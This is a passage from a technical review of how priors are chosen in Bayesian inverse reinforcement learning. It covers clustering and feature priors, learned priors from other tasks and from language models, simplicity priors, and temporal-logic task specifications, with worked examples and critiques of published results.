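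The last test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and one who rushed to the end. The Dirichlet process sorted the trajectories into five groups, placing one of the coin collector's with the expert's and one of the enemy killer's in a group of its own.

These groups need not correspond to people, or even to rewards. The driver who wants cell 3 and the driver who dislikes "left" behave identically in the old corridor. If an observer's base distribution is continuous, more data from that corridor would make the observer more confident that there is only one group, because two independent draws from the distribution would almost never predict exactly the same behaviour. After the rewiring, an apprentice that used one reward for both drivers would serve at least one of them badly.

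### The concentration parameter

Before any data, the expected number of groups among $N$ items is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\eta}{\eta+i-1}.$$

With η = 1 this comes to 3.6 groups for 20 trajectories and 8.2 for 2,000, so under the prior new kinds of demonstrator keep appearing, but ever more slowly. A higher η makes small groups more likely. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017), which combines the same process with maximum entropy IRL, warns that the result can be many groups with only a few demonstrations each. With a low η, the prior may instead absorb a rare demonstrator into the majority. If 99 trajectories belong to one group and η is 1, the hundredth is more likely to belong to a new group only if it is more than 99 times as probable under a new reward, averaged over the base distribution, as under that group's reward.

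Neither of the 2012 papers reports a value for η or tests how much it matters. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, do both for a version of Choi and Kim's model. They used a 10×10 object world with two types of simulated demonstrator. One type liked red objects and avoided blue ones, and the other did the reverse. Each type supplied ten 20-step trajectories. The sampler redraws every group assignment and reward once per sweep, and the table shows its results after 300 sweeps. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement with the true grouping, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The expected numbers of groups come from the formula above.

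| η | Groups expected before the data | Groups found (truth: 2) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 0.458 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 4 | 0.547 |

A tenfold increase in η added one group. But each row is a single run from the same random seed, and the identical results in the first three rows suggest that the sampler had stopped at the same temporary solution. With η = 5 and 500 sweeps, it found two groups and assigned all 20 trajectories correctly, so the table reflects the effect of stopping early as well as the effect of the prior.

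The choice of η should generally have little effect when trajectories are long and the demonstrators differ clearly. Raising η from 1 to 10 multiplies the odds of a new group by 10, and a few informative actions can provide as much evidence. At η = 5, the prior probability of exactly two groups was only about 1 in 2,400, yet the sampler still settled on two. The choice of η matters more when behaviour overlaps, but no value may be good enough. With a third type of demonstrator, agreement with the true grouping was 0.58 and did not improve for any η between 5 and 15. On a second grid, agreement was 0.48, and the sampler kept merging two of the types.

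The run with perfect grouping still recovered the rewards poorly. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled each weight vector to length 1 and measured its distance from the nearest recovered one. The average distance in that run was 1.355, close to the 1.41 between two vectors at right angles. A single reward fitted to all the data did better, at 1.194. Part of the error was unavoidable because the grid contained no blue objects, so the trajectories gave no evidence about the weight on blue.

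Their main contribution is speed, which they gain by dividing the trajectories among several processors. Each processor runs a sweep on its own share, and the processors then merge their groups. The following results are for 100 sweeps on the same 20 trajectories.

| Processors | Seconds | Speedup | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
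| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

At the peak speedup of 4.79, the grouping was little better than chance. The merging step combines two groups only if their weights agree to within one millionth. Each processor adjusts the weights slightly differently, so one group soon becomes several. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating all the weights on one processor to fix this, but they have not tested it. The weight error is poor throughout, staying between 1.15 and 1.37 as processors are added, so its stability does not support their argument that the rewards remain accurate.

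### Features built from simpler ones

The Indian buffet process lets an item have any number of features, without fixing how many features exist, whereas the Chinese restaurant process puts each item in exactly one group. Items are described as customers at a buffet with unlimited dishes, and features as the dishes they take. The first customer takes a number of dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\eta$. Customer $i$ takes each previously taken dish $j$ with probability $\zeta_j/i$, where $\zeta_j$ is the number of earlier customers who took it, then adds a Poisson number of new dishes with mean $\eta/i$. With $\eta = 2$, the third customer has a 2/3 chance of taking a dish that both predecessors took and a 1/3 chance of taking a dish that only one took, and adds 2/3 of a new dish on average.

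*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) uses this process to build the features of a linear reward. The customers are simple yes-or-no features that an expert supplies, such as "highway" or "above 40 mph". Each dish is a composite feature, which is true when all the simple features assigned to it are true. The prior also allows negation, so a composite can require "not a highway", and it favours using few simple features overall. Each composite feature has its own weight with an independent prior.

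They tested the method on the object world of Levine and colleagues, with 128 simple features and a reward of 1 or −2 near certain coloured objects. It did about as well as the Gaussian process method when the demonstrator was optimal, and better when the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time. It also did better than FIRL, the earlier feature-building method, with 4 composite features to FIRL's 21. Two of the four matched the true rule exactly. A third added a penalty that depended on the distance to an object of an irrelevant colour, so the learned reward in the penalised area was about −11 or −19, depending on where that object was. On a simulated highway, the method did slightly worse than the Gaussian process method.

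The most realistic test used 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a map of 20,531 road segments. Each method learned from four fifths of the trips, then predicted the drivers' turns and routes on the rest. Route accuracy is the share of the distance for which the method predicted the right road.

| Method | Turns predicted | Route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, simple features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
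| Weights set by counting features | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| MAP Bayesian IRL, simple features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Composite features, MAP | 86.2% | 48.4% |
| Composite features, posterior mean | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The two MAP rows come closest to isolating the effect of the prior on features, since both use the Boltzmann likelihood. Composite features added 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.6 for routes, against standard errors for the simple-feature method of 0.6 and 0.9. The gain is modest, but it comes from real drivers, whose rewards were not chosen to suit the model. The features are also easy to interpret. The heaviest penalty was for hard left turns, and the next heaviest was for any turn on a highway except a gentle right, which drivers make to take an exit.

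*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) classes this use of the Indian buffet process as feature selection, because someone must supply the basic features it combines. In the taxi model, these were road types, speed limits, lanes, one-way streets and turn angles. If drivers took detours to avoid rush-hour traffic, the model could only attribute those detours to the roads themselves.

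## Priors learned from other tasks, other people and language models

An observer who has watched many drivers can estimate how their reward functions vary and use that distribution, rather than a guess, as the prior for the next driver. The same method works for one person who performs many related tasks.

### A model with two levels

Let $\theta$ describe the population, for example the average reward of each state and how much it varies between people. Each person or task $m$ has its own reward $R_m$, and the demonstrations $D_m$ depend on that reward alone:

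$$\theta\sim p(\theta),\qquad R_m\sim p(R\mid\theta),\qquad D_m\sim p(D\mid R_m).$$

After $M$ people, the observer updates the distribution over $\theta$ and averages over it to get a prior for the next person:

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{m=1}^{M}\int p(D_m\mid R)\,p(R\mid\theta)\,dR,$$

$$p(R_{M+1}\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)=\int p(R\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_1,\dots,D_M)\,d\theta.$$

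The researcher still chooses the hyperprior $p(\theta)$ and the family of distributions $p(R\mid\theta)$. A common shortcut, empirical Bayes, uses only the best-fitting $\theta$ and ignores the uncertainty about it.

Suppose every driver in the corridor wants either cell 3 or cell 1, $\theta$ is the share who want cell 3, and the hyperprior is uniform. After nine drivers who clearly want cell 3, the probability that the tenth wants cell 1 is 1/11, or 9%. If she starts by pressing "left" in cell 3, it rises to 42%. An observer who began with even odds would put it at 88% after the same press. Empirical Bayes would estimate the share who want cell 3 at 100%, so the probability that the tenth driver wants cell 1 would stay at zero whatever she did.

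Data from more drivers reduce the influence of the hyperprior, but only on what we can infer from behaviour. If all the drivers use the same corridor, each integral above depends only on how $\theta$ distributes the informed part $\phi$. Even data from a thousand drivers would therefore not show whether drivers want cell 3 or dislike "left".

Drivers in a different environment can show how common the goal reward is. Suppose 20 drivers work at a second site, where the wires are swapped. Eighteen of them press "left", as drivers with the goal reward would, and two keep pressing "right". With a uniform hyperprior on the share of goal-driven drivers, the next driver has the goal reward with probability 19/22, or 86%. An apprentice that has watched its own driver only in the old corridor can use this probability after a rewiring. Planning for the mean reward then favours driving to cell 3, because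 86% is above the 64% threshold for doing so. The method of Cao and colleagues needs two demonstrators with the same reward, whereas this one only needs the drivers at both sites to come from the same population.

### Priors on how well the demonstrator chooses

The observer can also put a prior on the demonstrator's skill. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, do this for a single task with a joint prior on rewards and policies. They draw a reward, draw β from a Gamma distribution, and let the two together determine a Boltzmann policy. In their experiments, the prior on β has mean 1 and the prior on each reward is uniform between 0 and 1. (As printed, their sampler divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior. The derivation that precedes it is correct.)

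On random MDPs and mazes, the apprentice's policy was better than the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. MWAL and the methods of Ng and Russell and of Ramachandran and Amir generally failed to improve on the demonstrator's policy. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame the result for Ramachandran and Amir's method on its "very restrictive prior", but their comparison doesn't establish this. They write the method's likelihood without the Boltzmann denominator, so adding a positive constant to every state's reward makes a reward function more probable. They also started the method's sampler from Ng and Russell's solution, and report that it improved only slightly on that solution.

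*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, by the same two researchers, extends the model to a population of tasks, each with its own reward and β. They chose a Dirichlet prior, which fixes the total reward, partly to separate the reward from β, but the separation is incomplete. In the corridor, the rewards (0, 0, 1) with β = 4 and (¼, ¼, ½) with β = 16 both sum to 1 and predict identical behaviour.

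The paper also offers an alternative to the Boltzmann model, which it calls awkward and hard to justify. The alternative is a prior on $\varepsilon$, a limit on how much value the demonstrator's policy loses in any state. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer a distribution over policies from the demonstrations, without reference to rewards.
2. For each policy $\pi$ and each $\varepsilon$, keep only the rewards under which $\pi$ loses less than $\varepsilon$ in every state, and spread the probability over them according to a base prior.
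3. Average over the policies and over the prior on $\varepsilon$:

$$p(R\mid D)=\int\!\!\int p(R\mid\varepsilon,\pi)\,p(\varepsilon)\,p(\pi\mid D)\,d\varepsilon\,d\pi.$$

Suppose the observer has established that the driver always presses "right", and initially considers three rewards equally likely. If the prior on $\varepsilon$ is exponential with mean ½, the posterior is as follows.

| Reward of cells 1, 2 and 3 | Most that "always right" loses in any cell | Posterior probability |
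|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.48 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0.48 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.05 |

The constant reward is as probable as the true one because the optimality prior depends only on whether the observed policy is good enough. The Boltzmann likelihood would rule the constant reward out. More demonstrations would not help, because they enter the formula only through the policy, which the observer already knows. The optimality model is easier to justify than the Boltzmann one, but the inferred reward depends more on the base prior.

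In a chain of five states with a single task, the optimality model consistently did better than imitating the demonstrator. The Boltzmann model improved slowly with more data. Part of the difference comes from the sampling method, since the Boltzmann version drew candidates from the prior and few of them fitted a long demonstration.

The tests with several tasks used the Boltzmann model. With ten demonstrations in total, its advantage over the imitator grew as the number of tasks rose from 1 to 10. A second test used random MDPs with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration of each. The two-level model had lower policy loss than a model with a single reward for all the demonstrations, and the gap widened with the number of tasks. This shows that treating different tasks as one increases policy loss. It is weaker evidence for the value of a learned prior, because the test did not include a comparison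 with separate inference for each task. The true rewards also came from Dirichlet distributions, the family that the model assumes.

### Staying close to the average task

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do make the comparison with separate inference. They choose the weights $w_i$ for each task to maximise

$$\log p(D_i\mid w_i)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w_i-\bar w\rVert^2,$$

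where $\bar w$ is the average of the current estimates across tasks. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with mean $\bar w$ and variance $1/\lambda$. The demonstrations determine the mean, and the researcher sets the variance. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, but its gradient matches the version here.)

The test used a 9×9 gridworld containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both, but all three felt the same about the other materials. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories from each of two demonstrators and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. With two trajectories from that demonstrator, it found a near-optimal policy for them in all five runs. Without the other demonstrators' data, the same method needed at least 50 trajectories, even in its best run. Fitting a single reward to all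 the demonstrations worked for the demonstrator who liked both metals, but the resulting policy never earned a positive total reward for either of the others.

The learned prior helped even though it was partly wrong. For the demonstrator who liked only silver, the other two tasks both suggested that gold was valuable. Every method failed here when given no trajectories of the new task, so the one or two trajectories must have corrected the estimate.

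The strength of the prior, λ, mattered most when data were scarce. After 20 trajectories, all three values tested (0.01, 0.1 and 1) led to near-optimal policies. The best and most consistent results came from 0.1, and Gleave and Habryka suspect that 1 made the estimate too sensitive to the other tasks. The comparison with separate inference uses the value that did best on this problem, so a user who had to choose λ in advance might gain less.

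The algorithm had no information about what each cell contained, so it learned a separate reward for each one. It carried over only which cells were good or bad, which would be useless on a rearranged grid. A second version used neural networks for the reward, but it failed on a task in which a car had to reach one of two flags and the correct flag changed sides between episodes. The single-task method it was built on could not solve that task even with 100 trajectories.

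### Learned starting points

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn rewards from images, so that what they learn can carry over to new layouts. They use the training tasks to find a good starting point $w_0$ for the weights of a neural network. For each task $i$, they split the demonstrations in two, adjust the weights to fit the first part, and measure the error $L$ on the second:

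$$w_i=w_0-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(w_0),\qquad \min_{w_0}\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(w_i).$$

For a new task, the method starts from $w_0$ and takes a few gradient steps on the new demonstrations. Stopping early keeps the weights near $w_0$, much as a Gaussian prior centred there would.

A single weight makes the link exact. Let the error be a parabola with curvature $h$ around the best-fitting weight. After $k$ steps of size α, the fraction of the original distance that remains is $q=(1-\alpha h)^k$. A MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$ leaves the fraction $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$. The two agree when

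$$\lambda=\frac{q}{1-q}\,h.$$

If $\alpha h=0.1$, taking one gradient step is equivalent to using a prior that counts nine times as much as the demonstrations, and taking 20 steps is equivalent to using one that counts 0.14 times as much. Xu and colleagues found that performance on new tasks kept improving up to 20 steps even when they had trained with one, which suggests that the best prior for a new task was much weaker than the one used in training. Because their error is averaged over demonstrations, the prior's relative weight depends only on the number of steps for a given $\alpha h$, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference it would fall as demonstrations accumulated. They describe the link to a Gaussian prior as a coarse approximation for neural networks.

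One of two sets of experiments used SpriteWorld, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach one object while avoiding two others. The researchers trained the method on 1,000 tasks and tested each new reward after rearranging the objects. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the learned starting point led to substantially lower policy loss than a random one, even with objects that had not appeared in training. With 20 or more, a random starting point did as well.

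The second set took place in simulated houses, with 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The agent had to reach a place or object, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table gives success rates.

| New task | From scratch | Starting point fitted to the average task | Learned starting point | Learned starting point, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, familiar house | 42.4% | 37.3% | 52.3% | 6.0% |
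| Reach, familiar house | 87.9% | 83.7% | 90.7% | 35.3% |
| Carry, new house | 48.1% | 38.3% | 56.3% | 4.3% |
| Reach, new house | 89.9% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 34.6% |

The learned starting point added 8 to 10 percentage points on the harder task and 1 to 3 on the easier one. The paper also reports overall success rates of 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones, compared with 65.4% and 76.5% for training from scratch. These overall gains look too large, because the overall rates for the other methods in the table match a fixed mix of the two kinds of task, and the same mix would give the learned starting point only about 72% and 80%.

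Fitting the network to the average training task did worse than starting from scratch in all four rows. A single reward that suits the average task moderately well can be a poor starting point if it is hard to adjust.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) represents the differences between tasks with a hidden variable $m$, which might stand for the location of the goal. One network gives the reward for every state, action and value of $m$, and a distribution $p(m)$ gives the probability of each kind of task. The method can be used without knowing $p(m)$, the value of $m$ behind each demonstration, or the transition probabilities. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that methods of this kind train a policy that depends on the hidden variable and maximise the mutual information between the variable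 and the trajectories, so that the behaviour reveals which task it belongs to. Otherwise the network could learn a single compromise reward that does not depend on $m$.

Drawing $m$ from $p(m)$ and computing the network's reward function for that $m$ gives a sample from the learned prior. If $m$ consists of two numbers, the prior covers only a two-dimensional family of reward functions, however large the network is. If a person's reward function lies outside that family, the inferred one is the closest match within it.

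### Goals in a building game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) needed a distribution over far more goals than earlier work used. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. This is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward that the assistant doesn't know at first. The plan specifies one of ten block types, including air, for each location, so there are about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The reward is 1 for a correct change to a block and −1 for an incorrect one.

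A uniform prior would be useless here because the assistant would dig up the site and build nothing. If all ten types were equally likely at each location, independently of the other locations, the expected reward would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for placing a block in an empty spot and +0.8 for removing a block of untouched ground.

The researchers instead used houses from an earlier study, whose participants had been asked to build any house they liked. They scaled the houses down where necessary and divided them into a training set and a test set. During training, the assistant helps a simulated person build houses from the training set, and a neural network learns to predict the block type at each location from everything that has happened so far. These predictions serve as the posterior, and the assistant never calculates a prior explicitly. The reward is a sum over locations, so the separate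 predictions are enough to calculate the expected reward of each action.

The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised changes from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap.

The simulated person was also based on data, namely recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. Models that assumed near-optimal behaviour, including one close to the Boltzmann demonstrator, predicted these people's actions poorly. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

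In the main test, 16 participants each built a different house from the test set. After a practice round, participants built their house four more times, once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order.

| Assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

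The study shows that an assistant can use a learned distribution over a very large set of goals to help real people with houses it has never seen. It doesn't measure how much the distribution contributed, because the imitation-based assistant had learned from the same training houses. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the study didn't test the assistant on other kinds of structures, such as bridges or statues.

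### Hypotheses from language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want, so they are a possible source of priors when there is no data from other tasks. A language model can supply the prior by proposing goals and estimating how likely each one is before anyone acts. It can also supply the likelihood by predicting what a person with a given goal would do. Recent systems that combine language models with Bayesian inference often use them for the likelihood.

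In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has a set of structures that its human partner might be building. A language model predicts the partner's actions for each structure and compares these predictions with the observed actions. This avoids calculating an optimal policy for every structure. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses a language model to estimate how probable each action is given a person's goal and beliefs.

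Two other systems use a language model to propose hypotheses. *AutoToM* (2025) samples possible values for each hidden mental variable, such as what a person believes, and discards the unlikely ones before applying Bayes' rule to the rest. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes preferences an agent might have and predicts how the agent would act under each. The system then weighs these hypotheses against the agent's actual choices.

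Proposing hypotheses amounts to choosing a prior, even if the system treats them as equally likely, because any hypothesis missing from the list has probability zero. If a language model generates the true goal 2% of the time, 20 independent samples will miss it with probability $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Observing more behaviour cannot recover the missing goal unless the system samples more hypotheses from the language model. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) widens the range of hypotheses from a fixed list of goals to Python programs, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. It scores each program by how well it explains the demonstration, assuming a planner with limited rationality.

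In the corridor, a language model would probably rate it more likely that the driver wants something at the right-hand end than that she dislikes the "left" button. Demonstrations in the old corridor could not supply this ranking, or correct it if it was wrong.

One could test this prior by replacing the language model's probabilities with equal ones, keeping the likelihood and the list of hypotheses fixed, and comparing the two priors on people whose goals are known, preferably after a change of environment. The second study in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* tests how well language models draw conclusions from a prior, but not whether they can supply a good one. It gives several models the same hypotheses and compares different ways of reasoning about them, along with an exact Bayesian calculation.

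### A newcomer unlike the rest

A learned prior is most useful when people resemble one another, because it can then be narrow, but a narrow prior also does the most harm to someone who is different. Suppose that, among the people observed so far, liking for some feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and that a newcomer's liking is 1. Each observation of her behaviour measures this liking with an error of standard deviation 1, and the observations happen to average exactly 1.

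| Observations | Estimate with the learned prior | Estimate with a prior of standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.99 ± 0.10 |

The figures after ± are posterior standard deviations. After ten observations, the estimate from the learned prior is off by more than nine posterior standard deviations. In this model, the posterior standard deviation depends on the number of observations but not on their values, so surprising behaviour never makes the apprentice less confident. Planning for the worst cases in its posterior would not protect the apprentice either, because the newcomer's true preference lies far outside the range of those cases.

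One remedy is to reserve some prior probability for people unlike those already observed. If the prior puts 5% of people in a wider population with standard deviation 1, the probability that the newcomer belongs to it reaches 50% after ten such observations and 97% after 20. But if everyone observed so far was alike, their behaviour gives little evidence of how common different people are or what they might want, so the researcher has to choose both by hand.

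Average results can hide a learned prior's failures on unusual people. If an apprentice succeeds with 90% of ordinary people but never with the unusual 1%, its overall success rate falls by less than one point. Held-out tasks from the same source may contain no unusual people. Xu and colleagues state the usual assumption, that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. They tested new objects and new houses, but in every SpriteWorld task, the demonstrator's penalty for crossing grass was twice the penalty for crossing dirt. Their tests included no one who preferred grass, a preference the prior had not been trained on.

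## Simplicity priors and their limits

Ng and Russell remarked in 2000 that a reward function is often a much more parsimonious description of behaviour than a list of actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still quotes the remark. For example, "She wants to be at the right-hand end" explains a driver's presses in a corridor of any length. This suggests giving simple rewards a higher prior probability, which requires no data from other people or tasks. But a reward that is simple in one sense can be complicated in another.

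### Three meanings of simple

A reward can be simple because few states have a non-zero reward. If each of $n$ states has a non-zero reward with probability $\epsilon$, a reward function with $k$ non-zero states has a prior proportional to

$$\epsilon^{k}(1-\epsilon)^{n-k}.$$

The Laplace prior is a smooth relative of this one that penalises the size of rewards instead of counting them.

A reward can also be simple because it has a short formula in some chosen language. Take a grid of 64 by 64 cells with a reward of 0 or 1 in each, and a language of eight symbols for saying which cells have a 1. The symbols are "row is even", "column is even", "row is", "column is", "and", "or", "not" and "same as", which holds when two statements are both true or both false. Each symbol takes 3 bits, and the number after "row is" or "column is" takes 6 more. If "and", "or", "not" and "same as" come before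 the statements they apply to, a formula needs no brackets or end marker. Tossing a fair coin for each bit then produces a formula $f$ of length $\ell(f)$ with probability

$$p(f)=2^{-\ell(f)}.$$

The third meaning of simplicity uses a general-purpose programming language instead of a restricted one to describe rewards. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(R)$ is the length of the shortest program in that language that computes $R$, and the corresponding prior is proportional to $2^{-K(R)}$. No algorithm can calculate $K(R)$ for every reward $R$, but the length of any program that computes $R$ is an upper bound on $K(R)$.

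The three meanings rank the following rewards in three different ways.

| Cells with a reward of 1 | Non-zero cells | Bits in the small language | Bits in the shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered goals | 100 | 2,397 | at least 660 for almost every arrangement |
| The dark squares of a chessboard | 2,048 | 12 | at most 56 |
| The 1s among the binary digits of π, written row by row | about 2,000 | about 25,000, listing the cells | at most 520 |

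The upper bounds in the last column come from Python programs of 7 and 65 characters. The lower bound holds because there are far more arrangements of 100 goals than programs shorter than 660 bits. The small language has no arithmetic, so the digits of π need about as long a description in it as noise does, but in a general-purpose language their description is shorter than that of the scattered goals.

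Demonstrations can overcome a description-length prior if the rewards predict different behaviour. A formula 20 bits longer than its rival has about a millionth of the rival's prior probability. If it gives each observed choice a probability of 90%, where the rival gives 50%, it becomes the more probable of the two after 24 choices. If the two make the same predictions, it always remains less probable. In the corridor with two buttons, describing the goal reward takes one cell and one number, while the button reward takes three different penalties. A description-length prior would permanently favour the goal reward, and an apprentice that used it would still reach cell 3 after the rewiring.

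### Formulas about what must happen, and when

Some tasks depend on the order of events, which a reward for single states cannot express. Ankit Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, describe such tasks in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. A run of behaviour either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula works like a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole run. Every formula in their model joins three kinds of clause:

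- A condition must hold throughout, such as keeping both hands away from the centrepiece of a table.
- A subtask must eventually be completed if the occasion calls for it, such as putting out a bowl.
- One subtask must not be completed before another.

Their prior includes each candidate clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. Including a clause is therefore four times as probable as leaving it out, so this does not favour short formulas. The preference for simplicity comes from the template, which gives zero probability to every formula of another form. They tried three priors for the ordering clauses. The first allows only a single complete order of all the subtasks, the second divides the subtasks into separate chains, each with its own order, and the third arranges them in branching trees, using a rule similar to the Chinese restaurant process.

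The likelihood follows what psychologists call the size principle, which favors the more restrictive of two hypotheses that both fit the data. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the odds of the longer one double for each additional clause. Under a description-length prior, ten such demonstrations would offset the penalty for a clause that takes 10 bits to describe. When Shah and colleagues instead assigned the same likelihood to every formula that a demonstration satisfied, simple and uninformative formulas kept much of the posterior probability.

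*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller results of testing the model on simulated agents that visit numbered places while avoiding five threats, and on people laying a dinner table. The prior with a single complete order could express the task of visiting places but not the task of laying the table.

| Task | Separate chains | Trees |
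|---|---|---|
| Four places in a fixed order | exact formula, given enough demonstrations | closer with few demonstrations, still not exact with 30 |
| Five places, three of them in order | true formula in the top five from 10 demonstrations | the same |
| Five places in any order | true formula most probable from 10 demonstrations | the same, with more superfluous orderings in the posterior |
| Dinner table, up to 71 demonstrations | true formula always in the top five | one superfluous ordering with all 71 |

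In the dinner-table task, the correct order was large plate, small plate, bowl. With the tree prior, the inferred formula also required the fork to go down before the spoon, which happened in all but four of the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues say such additions arise because the tree prior favors long chains. But their published settings imply the opposite. For five places, the expected number of pairs with a fixed order, out of ten, is 5.2 under the chain prior and 1.3 under the tree prior. Another possible cause is that trees can express partial orders that chains cannot, so accidental regularities can enter the formula in more ways.

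The inferred formulas shared over 90% of their clauses with the true ones. In the simulated tasks, inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. An earlier search method took 33 minutes to find three-clause formulas, which captured none of the intended behaviour, and did not finish within 24 hours when allowed five clauses. These results are good, but the model's template fits every task in the test.

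Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, score a formula $\varphi$ by how much better the demonstrator satisfies it than chance would. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the share of the demonstrations $X$ that satisfy it, and $\tilde\varphi$ the share of runs that would satisfy it if every action were random. Then

$$P(\varphi\mid X)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(|X|\,\Big[\bar\varphi\ln\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi}+(1-\bar\varphi)\ln\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi}\Big]\Big)\quad\text{if }\bar\varphi\ge\tilde\varphi,$$

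and zero otherwise. If all of five demonstrations satisfy a formula that random actions satisfy a tenth of the time, its weight is $10^5$ times that of a formula that everything satisfies. Without the condition $\bar\varphi\ge\tilde\varphi$, a formula and its negation would have the same score. The condition therefore assumes that the demonstrator is at least as good as random at what she is trying to do.

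Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld where a robot had already been given the goals of reaching a yellow charging tile and avoiding red lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it one more rule, that a robot that has been in water must dry off before charging. The researchers generated 930 candidate formulas from a small grammar and gave them equal prior probability. The search took 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule. This result depended heavily on the grammar. Among all conceivable formulas, "do precisely what one of the five demonstrations did" would score highest, because random actions almost never satisfy it. The search avoided that answer only because it was not among the candidates.

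*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the time needed to estimate a formula's posterior probability from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) replaced the fixed list with a guided search through classes of automata too large to enumerate, though the automata were still defined over a small set of predefined features.

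### Rewards written as code

Since 2025, several systems have used general-purpose code instead of a special logic. *GRACE* (2025) gives demonstrations to a language model, which writes reward functions as programs and improves them by evolutionary search. The paper again argues for code on the grounds that rewards are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise them, and it reports accurate rewards that generalise well to held-out data. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* uses Python programs that take a description of every object in the scene, and its model of the demonstrator allows for imperfect movements and imperfect choices of steps. Such programs are appealing partly because they can be easy to read, but not all reward code is. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes the rewards produced by Eureka, a 2023 system that writes reward code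 from task descriptions, as useful but lacking interpretability and compositional structure.

When a language model proposes the programs, the prior depends on how often the model writes each program and is no longer $2^{-\ell}$. A long but familiar program can therefore be more probable than a short, unusual one.

### When the planner is unknown too

The systems above all assume something about how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. People make systematic errors, and an observer who mistakes an error for a preference will infer the wrong reward. It would be convenient to infer both the reward and the way of deciding, using simplicity to choose among the explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work. Their argument has five steps:

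1. A person's policy π is the output of a planner $p$, which represents how she decides, applied to a reward $R$. In symbols, $p(R)=\pi$.
2. The observer knows π completely, for every situation, and ranks the pairs $(p,R)$ that produce it by Kolmogorov complexity.
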